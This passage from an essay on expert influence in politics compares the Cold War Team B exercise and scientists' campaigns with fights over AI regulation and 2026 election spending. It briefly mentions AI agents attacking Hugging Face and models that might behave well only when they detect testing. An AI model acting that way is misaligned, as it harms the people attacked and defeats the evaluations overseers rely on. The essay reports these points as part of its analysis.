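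The CIA also roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet national product spent on defence, from 6–8% to 11–13%. Pipes (1986) recalled in *Team B*, a *Commentary* article defending the exercise, that this made the Soviet threat look much greater. But the CIA attributed the change mainly to inefficient Soviet arms factories, which meant that the Soviet Union was paying more for the same weapons than the agency had thought.

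These doubts reached the White House through the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of businessmen, retired officers and former officials. Board members Edward Teller and John Foster, who had both opposed the test ban in 1963, examined the estimates with Robert Galvin, the head of Motorola. In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Ford to let outside experts compete with the agencies. William Colby, the director of the CIA, doubted that an improvised group could do better, and had his own staff review the agency's record. According to the board's secretary, that review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had no grounds for refusing. Bush agreed to the experiment in June 1976.

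### How Team B worked

The CIA set up three outside teams. Two studied technical questions about Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third studied Soviet objectives, and "Team B" usually refers only to this team. Its chairman was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. His criticism of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, had interested Senator Jackson.

Accounts differ on who chose the members. Pipes wrote that he took two names from a CIA list and proposed the rest himself, and that the agency turned down two of his candidates. A CIA memo, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), supports him on at least one name, since it records that he hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), found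 that members of the advisory board took an active part in the selection.

Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA has since declassified, states that the team's members were "deliberately selected" from experts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. They included Nitze, two retired generals, and William Van Cleave, who had served on the first SALT delegation. Paul Wolfowitz came from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had been restaffed largely with sceptics after 1973.

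The team had at most twelve weeks, which its members admitted was too little. On November 5 it met the CIA's analysts, the "A Team", before a crowded room at the agency's headquarters. The CIA had sent junior staff, some barely out of graduate school, to argue with generals, professors and a former deputy secretary of defense. Pipes describes one analyst who sat with his mouth open, unable to answer a question. The Senate committee also thought the CIA had needlessly allowed a mismatch.

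Accounts also differ on how far the official estimate changed. Pipes says that by December the A Team agreed with his group on all essentials. Howard Stoertz, who had been responsible for the estimate, replied in a letter to *Commentary* that the agencies had grown more worried over several years because of the evidence, and had adopted only some of the outsiders' points. The Senate committee likewise rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate 180 degrees.

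### What Team B concluded

Team B mainly accused American analysts of "mirror-imaging", or crediting Soviet leaders with the motives Americans would have had in their place. It said the analysts relied on satellite photographs and intercepted signals and neglected what Soviet officers wrote for one another. The team argued that those writings treated nuclear weapons as instruments of war like any others. In its view, Soviet leaders wanted to deter an attack, but they also wanted to fight and win if deterrence failed. It held that their ultimate aim was "global Soviet hegemony" and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

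This directly attacked the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, which relied on both sides leaving their cities undefended. If the Soviet government meant to win, it would welcome American vulnerability and quietly reduce its own. Team B pointed to Soviet shelters, plans to evacuate cities and more than 700 hardened military sites. It noted that Soviet civil defence work had grown at about the time Moscow could expect a treaty limiting American missile defences.

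The argument was coherent, and the shelters were real. But a government that fears attack will also build shelters and bury its command posts, so these facts could not show which motive the Soviets had. Team B inferred the motive mostly from Russian history and Marxist doctrine.

### Team B's claims and later evidence

Some of Team B's claims were specific enough to check, including those about the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the CIA thought was meant for targets in Europe and China. Team B held that it could also attack the United States if it refuelled in the air, and expected perhaps 500 by early 1984. Anne Cahn, who had worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Carter, put the actual number for 1984 at 235. Garthoff confirms that the Soviet Union deployed the bomber for regional missions. Team B had acknowledged much of the evidence for this, including the shortage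 of tanker aircraft and the short practice flights. It countered with the kind of mirror-imaging it criticised in the CIA, pointing out that the United States planned to use a bomber with a shorter range, the FB-111, against Soviet targets.

Team B also suggested that the Soviet Union might already be using new ways to find submarines without the Americans knowing. Navies usually find submarines by listening, but Soviet scientists were also researching ways to detect a submarine's wake or its magnetic effects. Team B had no evidence of a working system that could threaten American missile submarines. It called this absence "difficult to understand" given how much the Soviet Union had spent, and treated the lack of evidence as a reason for concern. Its formal conclusion was more cautious, that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. The Soviet Navy did fit some submarines with wake sensors,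 but no system has come to light that could have tracked the American missile fleet across an ocean.

The team also described Soviet national product as "large and expanding" and saw no prospect that civilian needs would limit military spending. In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, the year of the report.

Evidence on the central claim, that Soviet leaders sought to win a nuclear war, took longer to appear. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet documents to examine the missiles of the 1970s and concluded that they could not seriously threaten the American force, and that the Soviet Union had neither a plan nor the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. American estimates had overstated the missiles' accuracy. This reflects badly on the whole exercise, because one of the technical teams the Senate committee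 praised had been set up to examine accuracy, and Pipes's team cited its work when accusing the CIA of underestimating Soviet progress.

Former Soviet officials gave similar testimony after the Cold War. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, they recalled that their side had accepted deterrence by the late 1960s and that the high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be. Soviet officers had also feared an American attack. They saw from satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and poorly protected, and concluded that the United States must intend to strike first. Retired officials have reasons to say their intentions were defensive, but Podvig's documents support their account.

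### Cahn's criticism and Pipes's defence

Cahn reviewed the declassified report in the 1993 *Bulletin* article *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, to which the historian John Prados also contributed. The article asked whether the exercise had contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. Cahn found the team wrong on one weapon after another and regarded the exercise as a political attack on détente. Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, concluded that virtually all of the team's criticisms "proved to be wrong". Paul Warnke, quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, thought that the choice of members had made the exercise futile. The Senate committee had similarly called the outcome "predetermined" in 1978.

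Pipes answered that his team's job was to make the strongest case against the official view, and that nobody had told him to balance it. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan agreed. He wrote that if the government had wanted to know why it had believed in the missile gap, it would have asked people who had doubted the gap. This is a good defence of how Bush's staff chose the team, because a one-sided panel can be useful if officials then weigh its case against others. But newspapers reported Team B's conclusions as the findings of an expert review, and readers could not see the evidence.

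Pipes also complained, with some justification, that his critics discussed motives and never asked whether the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dismissed the members as spokesmen for the American right, and George Kistiakowsky called the affair a red herring, though neither had read the report. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the Senate committee judged the procedure without asking who was correct. But the government kept the report secret until the 1990s, so most of the people best able to test its claims could not do so.

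Pipes was right about the CIA's record in the 1960s and about mirror-imaging. Garthoff himself says that American analysts long failed to see why Soviet leaders wanted so many weapons aimed at Europe and Asia. But that did not mean the next error would be in the same direction. By 1976 the agencies had caught up with the Soviet build-up, and Team B pushed for higher estimates just as the growth in Soviet weapons purchases was ending. Team B's report still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of it, with an introduction arguing that some of the faults it described persist in American intelligence.

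### The Committee on the Present Danger

The *Boston Globe* reported on the secret exercise in October 1976, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page on December 26. Pipes had given the *Times* reporter an interview after a CIA official encouraged him to. Carter, who was about to take office, had promised to pursue SALT II and cut the defence budget.

By then a new organisation, the Committee on the Present Danger, was ready to take the argument to the public. A group of former officials had founded it earlier in 1976 but waited until nine days after the presidential election to announce it, because they wanted it to be bipartisan. A senator could not easily dismiss its leaders as cranks or partisans. They included Nitze, Eugene Rostow, the former secretary of state Dean Rusk, the union leader Lane Kirkland and David Packard, who had defended Safeguard as deputy defense secretary.

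Packard, a founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, gave some of the first money. The committee said it capped individual donations and took nothing from defence contractors. Foundations controlled by Richard Mellon Scaife, an heir to the Mellon banking fortune, also contributed. The committee held press conferences, paid for opinion polls and published figures on the military balance. Pipes wrote two of its main pamphlets, *What Is the Soviet Union Up To?* and *Why the Soviet Union Wants SALT II*. In July 1977 he published the secret report's argument in a *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War".

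After opposing Warnke's nomination in 1977, the committee's members turned to SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. They objected that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles of a kind the United States did not have, and that it left out the Backfire bomber, though Brezhnev had separately promised to build no more than 30 a year. Nitze testified against the treaty at length. In November the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported it by only 9 to 6, and in December the Armed Services Committee adopted a hostile report, with seven members abstaining and none opposed. Then Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

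The campaign had probably made it impossible for Carter to find the 67 Senate votes he needed for SALT II before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but nobody can prove this because the Senate never voted on the treaty. Public support for higher defence spending had begun to rise before the committee was founded in 1976, so the committee did not create that support, but gave it an argument and a target.

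Reagan was a member of the committee. Pipes counted nearly thirty other members whom Reagan chose for high posts in the first weeks of his administration, and later counts run higher. Richard Allen became national security adviser, William Casey took over the CIA, and Rostow took over the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Nitze led talks on missiles in Europe, and Pipes joined the National Security Council staff. Critics who had been attacking the arms controllers' treaties eight years earlier now held many of the arms controllers' jobs.

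### How the rival network won

The same method can be used on any subject. A rival network first needs people whose credentials match those of the experts it attacks, because an official who hears two former deputy secretaries disagree will treat the question as open. It also needs a worst-case argument that is hard to disprove with evidence. Claims about hidden intentions work well because the network can explain good behaviour as patience and a failure to find weapons as a sign of secrecy. The network then uses the press to reach voters and legislators, who can feel that caution favours the alarming view without settling the technical dispute. Finally, a candidate adopts the argument, wins and appoints the people who made it.

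Pipes complained that arms-control scientists had kept Teller and people who agreed with him off Eisenhower's science committee and then presented their own consensus as the only rational view. The exclusion made the arms controllers' advice more persuasive for years, much as Cross would predict of a cohesive group, but it also gave experienced opponents good reasons to build their own organisations.

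Winning did little to make the rival network's influence last. By 1986 Pipes was writing that the arms control lobby had regrouped and that the battle was "far from won". The next year Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Nitze had helped to negotiate.

### The AI accelerationists

The AI safety network's most successful opponents want governments to let AI develop as fast as possible. Some of them call this "effective accelerationism", a name that mocks effective altruism. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded an AI hardware company, helped start the movement online under a pseudonym. Its most prominent supporter is Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote an early web browser and now runs a large venture capital firm.

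In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen argued that intelligence has produced most human progress and that AI will give everyone more of it. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, so it has no more wish to kill anyone than a toaster has. He compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists of the Prohibition era, who sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful, and the bootleggers, who profited from the ban. In his account, big AI companies are the bootleggers, because licences would protect them from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the greatest danger was that China would achieve dominance in AI. In a manifesto that October, he added that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

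David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, made a more empirical argument in August 2025. He wrote that the "doomers" had predicted that one company's model would improve itself and leave every rival behind. In fact, he argued, several companies had models of similar ability, and people still had to tell the models what to do and check the results. That was a fair description of much of the market at the time. It has been harder to defend since AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although a supporter could reply that people had built the agents and set up the exercise.

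Sacks raised money for Donald Trump in 2024, and Andreessen endorsed him. In January 2025 Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a part-time post that let him stay at his investment firm. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, joined him as an adviser. Andreessen took no office at first, but he helped recruit staff for the new administration. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in his first week, and that July Sacks and two other officials signed a national plan to speed up AI development.

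This resembles the last stage of 1976–81, when a candidate brought the critics into office, more than the earlier stages. Sacks and Andreessen are investors and engineers, and their authority comes from having built companies. Yann LeCun, the scientist whose credentials best match those of Hinton and Bengio, shared the Turing Award with them and thinks fears of extinction are misplaced, but he did not join the administration. The accelerationists also did not need a secret review or much help from newspapers, because they could reach millions of people through their own podcasts and social media accounts.

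Team B also claimed that the government was underestimating a threat, whereas the accelerationists say that others exaggerate one. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". People in the AI safety network answer that the accelerationists use the fear of losing a race with China in the same way, to dismiss any rule that might slow American companies, so each side can compare the other to Team B.

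The comparison with Team B partly fits both the safety researchers and the accelerationists. Some safety researchers worry that an advanced model could behave well in tests because it detects that it is being tested. If they treated every good result as a sign of concealment, they would be repeating Team B's argument about Soviet submarines. Andreessen made a similar objection in 2023, when he asked what observation would prove the AI safety network wrong. Unlike Team B, researchers can train models to deceive and see whether their tests catch the deception. The accelerationists' claim about China is also partly testable, because Chinese companies release models that anyone can compare with American ones. But claims about how the Chinese government would use a lead depend on its intentions, which are as open to worst-case reasoning as Soviet aims were.

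In March 2026 Sacks gave up his post as AI adviser but remained co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, a descendant of PSAC. Trump appointed Andreessen to the same council. Despite the accelerationists' access, the administration they had helped to staff was still testing advanced models for dangerous abilities that autumn, and was arranging with China to exchange warnings about AI incidents.

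## Party politics and scientists' campaigns

The critics of SALT II got into government by joining a campaign whose candidate won. Some of the arms controllers had tried the same thing with the Democrats sixteen years earlier. Experts who take sides can gain posts and access if their party wins. But the other party may shut them out when it takes power, and its voters may stop believing them long before that.

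### The 1964 campaign for Johnson

In 1964 the Republicans nominated Senator Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the test ban treaty and had suggested letting NATO's commander use small nuclear weapons on his own authority. Scientists and Engineers for Johnson–Humphrey campaigned to defeat him and titled its campaign booklet *The Alternative is Frightening*. Its members included many veterans of the Manhattan Project and two former presidential science advisers, George Kistiakowsky (Eisenhower) and Jerome Wiesner (Kennedy). According to The New Atlantis (2004), the group raised half a million dollars, registered 50,000 members and paid for thousands of radio advertisements.

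The campaign quickly gave scientists access to the White House. Its director, MacArthur (1964), sent the biochemist Arthur Kornberg a telegram inviting him there with other well-known scientists to endorse the president's policies and discuss support for research. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks at a Meeting of "Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey"*, told the visitors that no president could make the vital decisions without the best scientific advice. Eight days later, several leading scientists spoke at a rally on the presidency in the atomic age. The Harvard Crimson's *Leading Scientists Support Johnson Hoffmann Aims* (1964) reported that every speaker argued that Goldwater was unfit for the office.

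Some supporters were also thinking about research funding. A piece in Chemical and Engineering News (1964) argued that most scientists wanted more of the federal research budget to go to basic and medical research, and that Goldwater offered them only a general opposition to spending. The comparison of the candidates was fair, but it made the scientists look more like an interest group.

Johnson won in a landslide, and almost certainly would have won without the scientists' support. Afterwards some of them had misgivings about mixing science with party politics. Their influence on Johnson didn't last. *Physicists and the elections*, in Physics Today, reported that by the 1966 elections the scientists who had supported him in 1964 had largely turned against his administration. Kistiakowsky opposed the Vietnam War but helped to design an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese infiltration,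 hoping it would help wind the war down. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, describes Kistiakowsky's dismay when military leaders used the work for the opposite purpose, after which he quietly resigned. In 1967 Johnson also overruled his science advisers on Sentinel.

### Nixon's advisers and the end of PSAC

Richard Nixon inherited PSAC, the White House science committee, in 1969. Its panels drew on several hundred scientists, and its main job was to give the president an independent check on what the departments told him. Several former members soon testified against his Safeguard missile defence. According to Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002), one senator said he could not find any former science adviser who favoured deploying it.

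The second dispute was over the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969. One panel, which included his own science adviser, found that a very high percentage of people would consider the sonic boom intolerable. The other, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended that the government withdraw its support. Yet the director of the SST project, William Magruder, assured Congress that the government's scientific advisers had seen no evidence that the plane was likely to harm the environment.

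von Hippel and Primack (1972) collected this and similar cases in *Science*. They argued that officials could mislead Congress by citing the authority of advisers whose reports were secret. In April 1970 Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Representative Henry Reuss about the Garwin report. He said it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was highly critical. *Advising or Legitimizing*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book, concludes that DuBridge meant to deceive him.

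Garwin was still a member of PSAC when a congressional committee invited him to testify. He gave his own criticisms of the SST, using only public sources to support them. He compared himself to "a lawyer who has many clients", who may work for a second client as long as he keeps the first one's secrets. The White House had some reason to object, because a president may stop asking for frank advice if his advisers argue against him in public. But officials were already misreporting the advice, so if Garwin had kept quiet, Congress would have gone on believing that the scientists approved. Congress cut off funding for the SST in March 1971, months before the government released Garwin's report.

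In the autumn of 1972 PSAC met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president, and learned that he was getting rid of it. Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, arrived late and met the physicist Luis Alvarez coming out, who told him, "We've been fired." On January 26, 1973, the White House announced that it would also abolish the Office of Science and Technology and the post of science adviser. Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* reported that Stever would take over some of the adviser's duties. Congress could have vetoed the plan within 60 days but hardly discussed it, and one congressman told Stever that he supposed a president could organise his White House as he liked.

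Bridger attributes PSAC's abolition to the advisers' public dissent, but Stever calls that explanation simplistic. By his account, the committee had been losing influence since 1961, when McGeorge Bundy enlarged the National Security Council's staff and took over the defence questions on which PSAC had built its reputation. Its new subjects, such as car emissions, rarely had clear technical answers, and Johnson had lost confidence in it over Vietnam. These changes explain why nobody fought to save PSAC, but not why Nixon's staff hated it so much that, as Stever recalled, they could not bear to hear its name.

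Neither of them blames the 1964 campaign. It may have made Republicans suspicious of scientists, but the dissenters of 1969–71 were arguing about missiles and aircraft, and a Republican president had created their committee, PSAC. PSAC also had no Act of Congress to protect it, unlike ACDA, which survived Nixon's purge that winter. It existed only because presidents wanted it. In Bridger's account, later advisers came more often from military and industrial work, and officials often expected them to approve decisions already made.

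### Physicists against the Strategic Defense Initiative

Congress restored the post of science adviser in 1976, but not the President's Science Advisory Committee. When President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against Soviet missiles, on television in March 1983, his adviser, George Keyworth, had known about the speech for only a few days. Most of the physicists who doubted that the shield would work had to say so from outside the government.

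The SDI office offered research money to universities and boasted of the thousands of replies it received. In June 1985 David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund at Cornell began collecting signatures for a pledge to refuse the money, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman organised a similar one at the University of Illinois. According to the text on the American Physical Society (APS) website, anyone who took part would lend their university's name to a dubious programme just when its managers wanted prestige to win over Congress. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that every application for funds would convey an "implicit scientific endorsement" of Reagan's plan. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, made the same complaint about the Pentagon in his commencement address that year.

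Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986. The signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to organisers' figures in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.

Polls suggest that the signers were fairly typical of their profession. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that 67% of 549 APS members surveyed thought it very unlikely that SDI could defend the whole population. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme, paid for that survey. But The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reported that Cornell researchers had polled 663 members of the National Academy of Sciences in relevant fields, and 78% strongly doubted that the system could be "survivable and cost effective".

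Some opponents of SDI also disliked the pledge, including Jack Ruina, who had helped write the Udaipur paper on missile defences. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he wrote that he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining research or pressuring colleagues. Kogut answered in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection. A boycott shows how strongly people feel, but a senator can learn little from it about whether a laser can destroy a missile.

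The APS report of April 1987 was more useful to that senator. The society had asked a group under Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories to study lasers and particle beams, the most ambitious part of the plan. The group saw secret data, and its members included scientists from Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and an air force weapons laboratory. It found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before it could be considered for missile defence, and that it would take ten years or more of intensive research just to decide whether such weapons could work. SDI officials called this too pessimistic, but they couldn't dismiss the group as campus activists.

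Each year Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for but kept the programme going. In 1987 it barred space tests that would have violated the ABM Treaty as usually read. Democrats had just won the Senate and the budget deficit was large, so it is hard to say how much the physicists contributed to these decisions. Their boycott probably had little effect, because weapons laboratories and contractors did most of the work on SDI.

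The physicists attacked SDI, a programme rather than a candidate, but opponents still organised against them. In 1984 three eminent physicists, Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend SDI. After the Cold War the institute turned to disputing the evidence on global warming.

### Experiments on endorsement and advocacy

Historical cases can't show whether the scientists lost trust because of their own conduct, since so much else was changing at the time. Experiments can isolate the effect of such conduct on trust, at least among the general public.

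In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer the economist Floyd Zhang ran a preregistered experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, which he published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. He randomly assigned participants to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement message greatly reduced trust in *Nature* as a source of scientific advice. When Zhang offered participants articles on vaccines, the message cut Trump supporters' requests for those from *Nature* by more than a third. Their trust in scientists in general also fell, though by much less. Biden supporters' trust in the journal rose slightly or stayed about the same. Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed participants' views of either candidate.

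The journal's editors replied that they would still endorse candidates when necessary. Zhang measured reactions minutes after people read the message, during a pandemic, and the effect may fade. But his data on article requests are more convincing than survey answers, because people who didn't request articles gave up information they might have used.

Advocating a policy seems to do less damage. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. Depending on the version, he reported a finding, urged action in general or recommended a particular policy. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. With about 200 people reading each version, the study could have missed a small loss of trust, but not one as large as Zhang found among Trump supporters.

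Scientists and their supporters held the March for Science in cities around the world in April 2017. The organisers called it non-partisan, though many marchers were protesting against the new Trump administration. The political scientist Matthew Motta surveyed the same Americans online just before and after the march. Liberals' opinions of scientists improved and conservatives' got worse, while opinions of scientific research barely changed. The study had no control group, so other news that week could have contributed, but the pattern fits Zhang's result.

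Officials of the two parties also differ in how much science they use. Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang (2025) traced the research cited in policy documents since 1995. Documents from Democratic-controlled congressional committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. Only 5–6% of the papers cited by either side were cited by both. Experts who try to influence policy mainly through research papers may therefore end up closer to Democrats without choosing a party.

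### AI opinion and the fight over state laws

Voters did not start out divided over AI in the way they are over climate change. In late 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025 the share was about half in each party, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026). The parties differ more on whom they trust to regulate AI. In 2025, with Trump in office, Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do it well.

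In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The AI safety network had lobbied against the moratorium, but so had many others. Republican governors didn't want to lose powers to Washington, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove it, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. The vote is good evidence that opposition to the AI industry crossed party lines, but because so many opponents had their own reasons, it is weak evidence of the network's influence.

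The industry's allies tried again by other routes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) give the sequence:

- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
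- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.
- Later that month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would require developers of the largest models to report incidents and undergo audits, but would stop states from adding duties of their own in those areas.

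Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His own bill would make companies publish safety protocols and protect employees who report problems.

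Some members of both parties want safety rules. Among Republicans, Celeste Maloy of Utah wants the government to evaluate AI systems for nuclear risks, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants people to be able to sue when AI agents hack them. Democrats generally go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Ted Lieu to require a way to shut systems down, and one from Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, to ban the release of superintelligence.

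### The super PACs and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. It copied the method of the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates of both parties and punish critics. A few months later, its opponents set up Public First, led by two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart.

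| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

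The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that the political committee Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. So developers or their leaders were paying for both sides, and Public First was open to the same charge of self-interest as its rival.

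Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary there in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. But the victory hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned gift of another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again.

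Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so its high success rate means little. Its riskier choices did badly. For example, it and a closely linked committee spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

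The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The second question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills. In polls before the election, voters did not rank AI among their most important issues, according to HR NEWS.

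The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law. Public First supported both. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported that the network had more success with Democrats and that several Republicans it backed lost. That was likely in a Democratic year, but it leaves the AI safety network with more allies among Democrats than among Republicans.

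Democratic candidates also campaigned against the technology industry itself. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election, mainly to Republicans. Casar, who leads the House progressives, said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". A politician with that aim may vote for safety rules but has no particular reason to trust researchers who work for Anthropic or are funded by a billionaire's grants.

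### Whether experts can stay out of party politics

On one view, experts choose to enter party politics and can avoid it. The scientists of 1964 chose to campaign, and so did *Nature*. The AI safety network has made similar choices. In 2022 a committee funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked on AI policy, in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn lost badly. Some activists still hope to stay out of party politics. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, said that climate change had become polarised and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs".

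On the other view, experts can hardly avoid a political fight once their advice threatens an organised interest. Nixon turned against his advisers because they advised against the SST, which he, Boeing and the aircraft unions wanted, even though they had not campaigned against him over it. Leading the Future started before Public First existed, and it attacked Bores because he had written a law. The industry would still have had reasons to defeat him if the safety donors had spent nothing on elections.

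The record supports the second view about opposition and the first about party labels. Any policy that costs companies money will create opponents, however tactfully experts recommend it. But the opponents need not all belong to one party. The Senate's 99–1 vote showed this, as did the Republican governor-elect of Florida, Byron Donalds, when he came out for state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. The experiments suggest that experts lose much more by endorsing a candidate than by arguing for a policy.

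Funding candidates in both parties, as Public First does, reduces the risk but does not remove it. The network's Republican allies have to win primaries in a party whose president has promised not to hold AI back. In November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preserve stronger state laws. Obernolte, whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, had not agreed to the changes. If Trahan goes ahead without him, she will probably get a stronger bill through the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which has only 56 Democrats. The bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Also in November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran as one of its three chairs.

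## The credibility of builders who warn about their own technology

Many of the people who tell Congress that AI is dangerous work for the companies that build it, or own shares in them. They know more about AI than almost anyone else, because they have used models that nobody outside the companies has seen. They also gain if investors think their products are powerful or if new rules hurt their competitors. The atomic scientists had a milder conflict of interest, since the bomb had made them famous and federal money paid for many of their laboratories.

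### What a warning is worth

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making. An action is better evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would find it harder to take. Giving up a fortune to warn about a danger is easier for someone who believes in the danger, so people who do it are more likely to be sincere.

Bayes' rule gives how much the warning should change a listener's belief. The listener multiplies their initial odds that the danger is real by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. The numbers in this example are invented.

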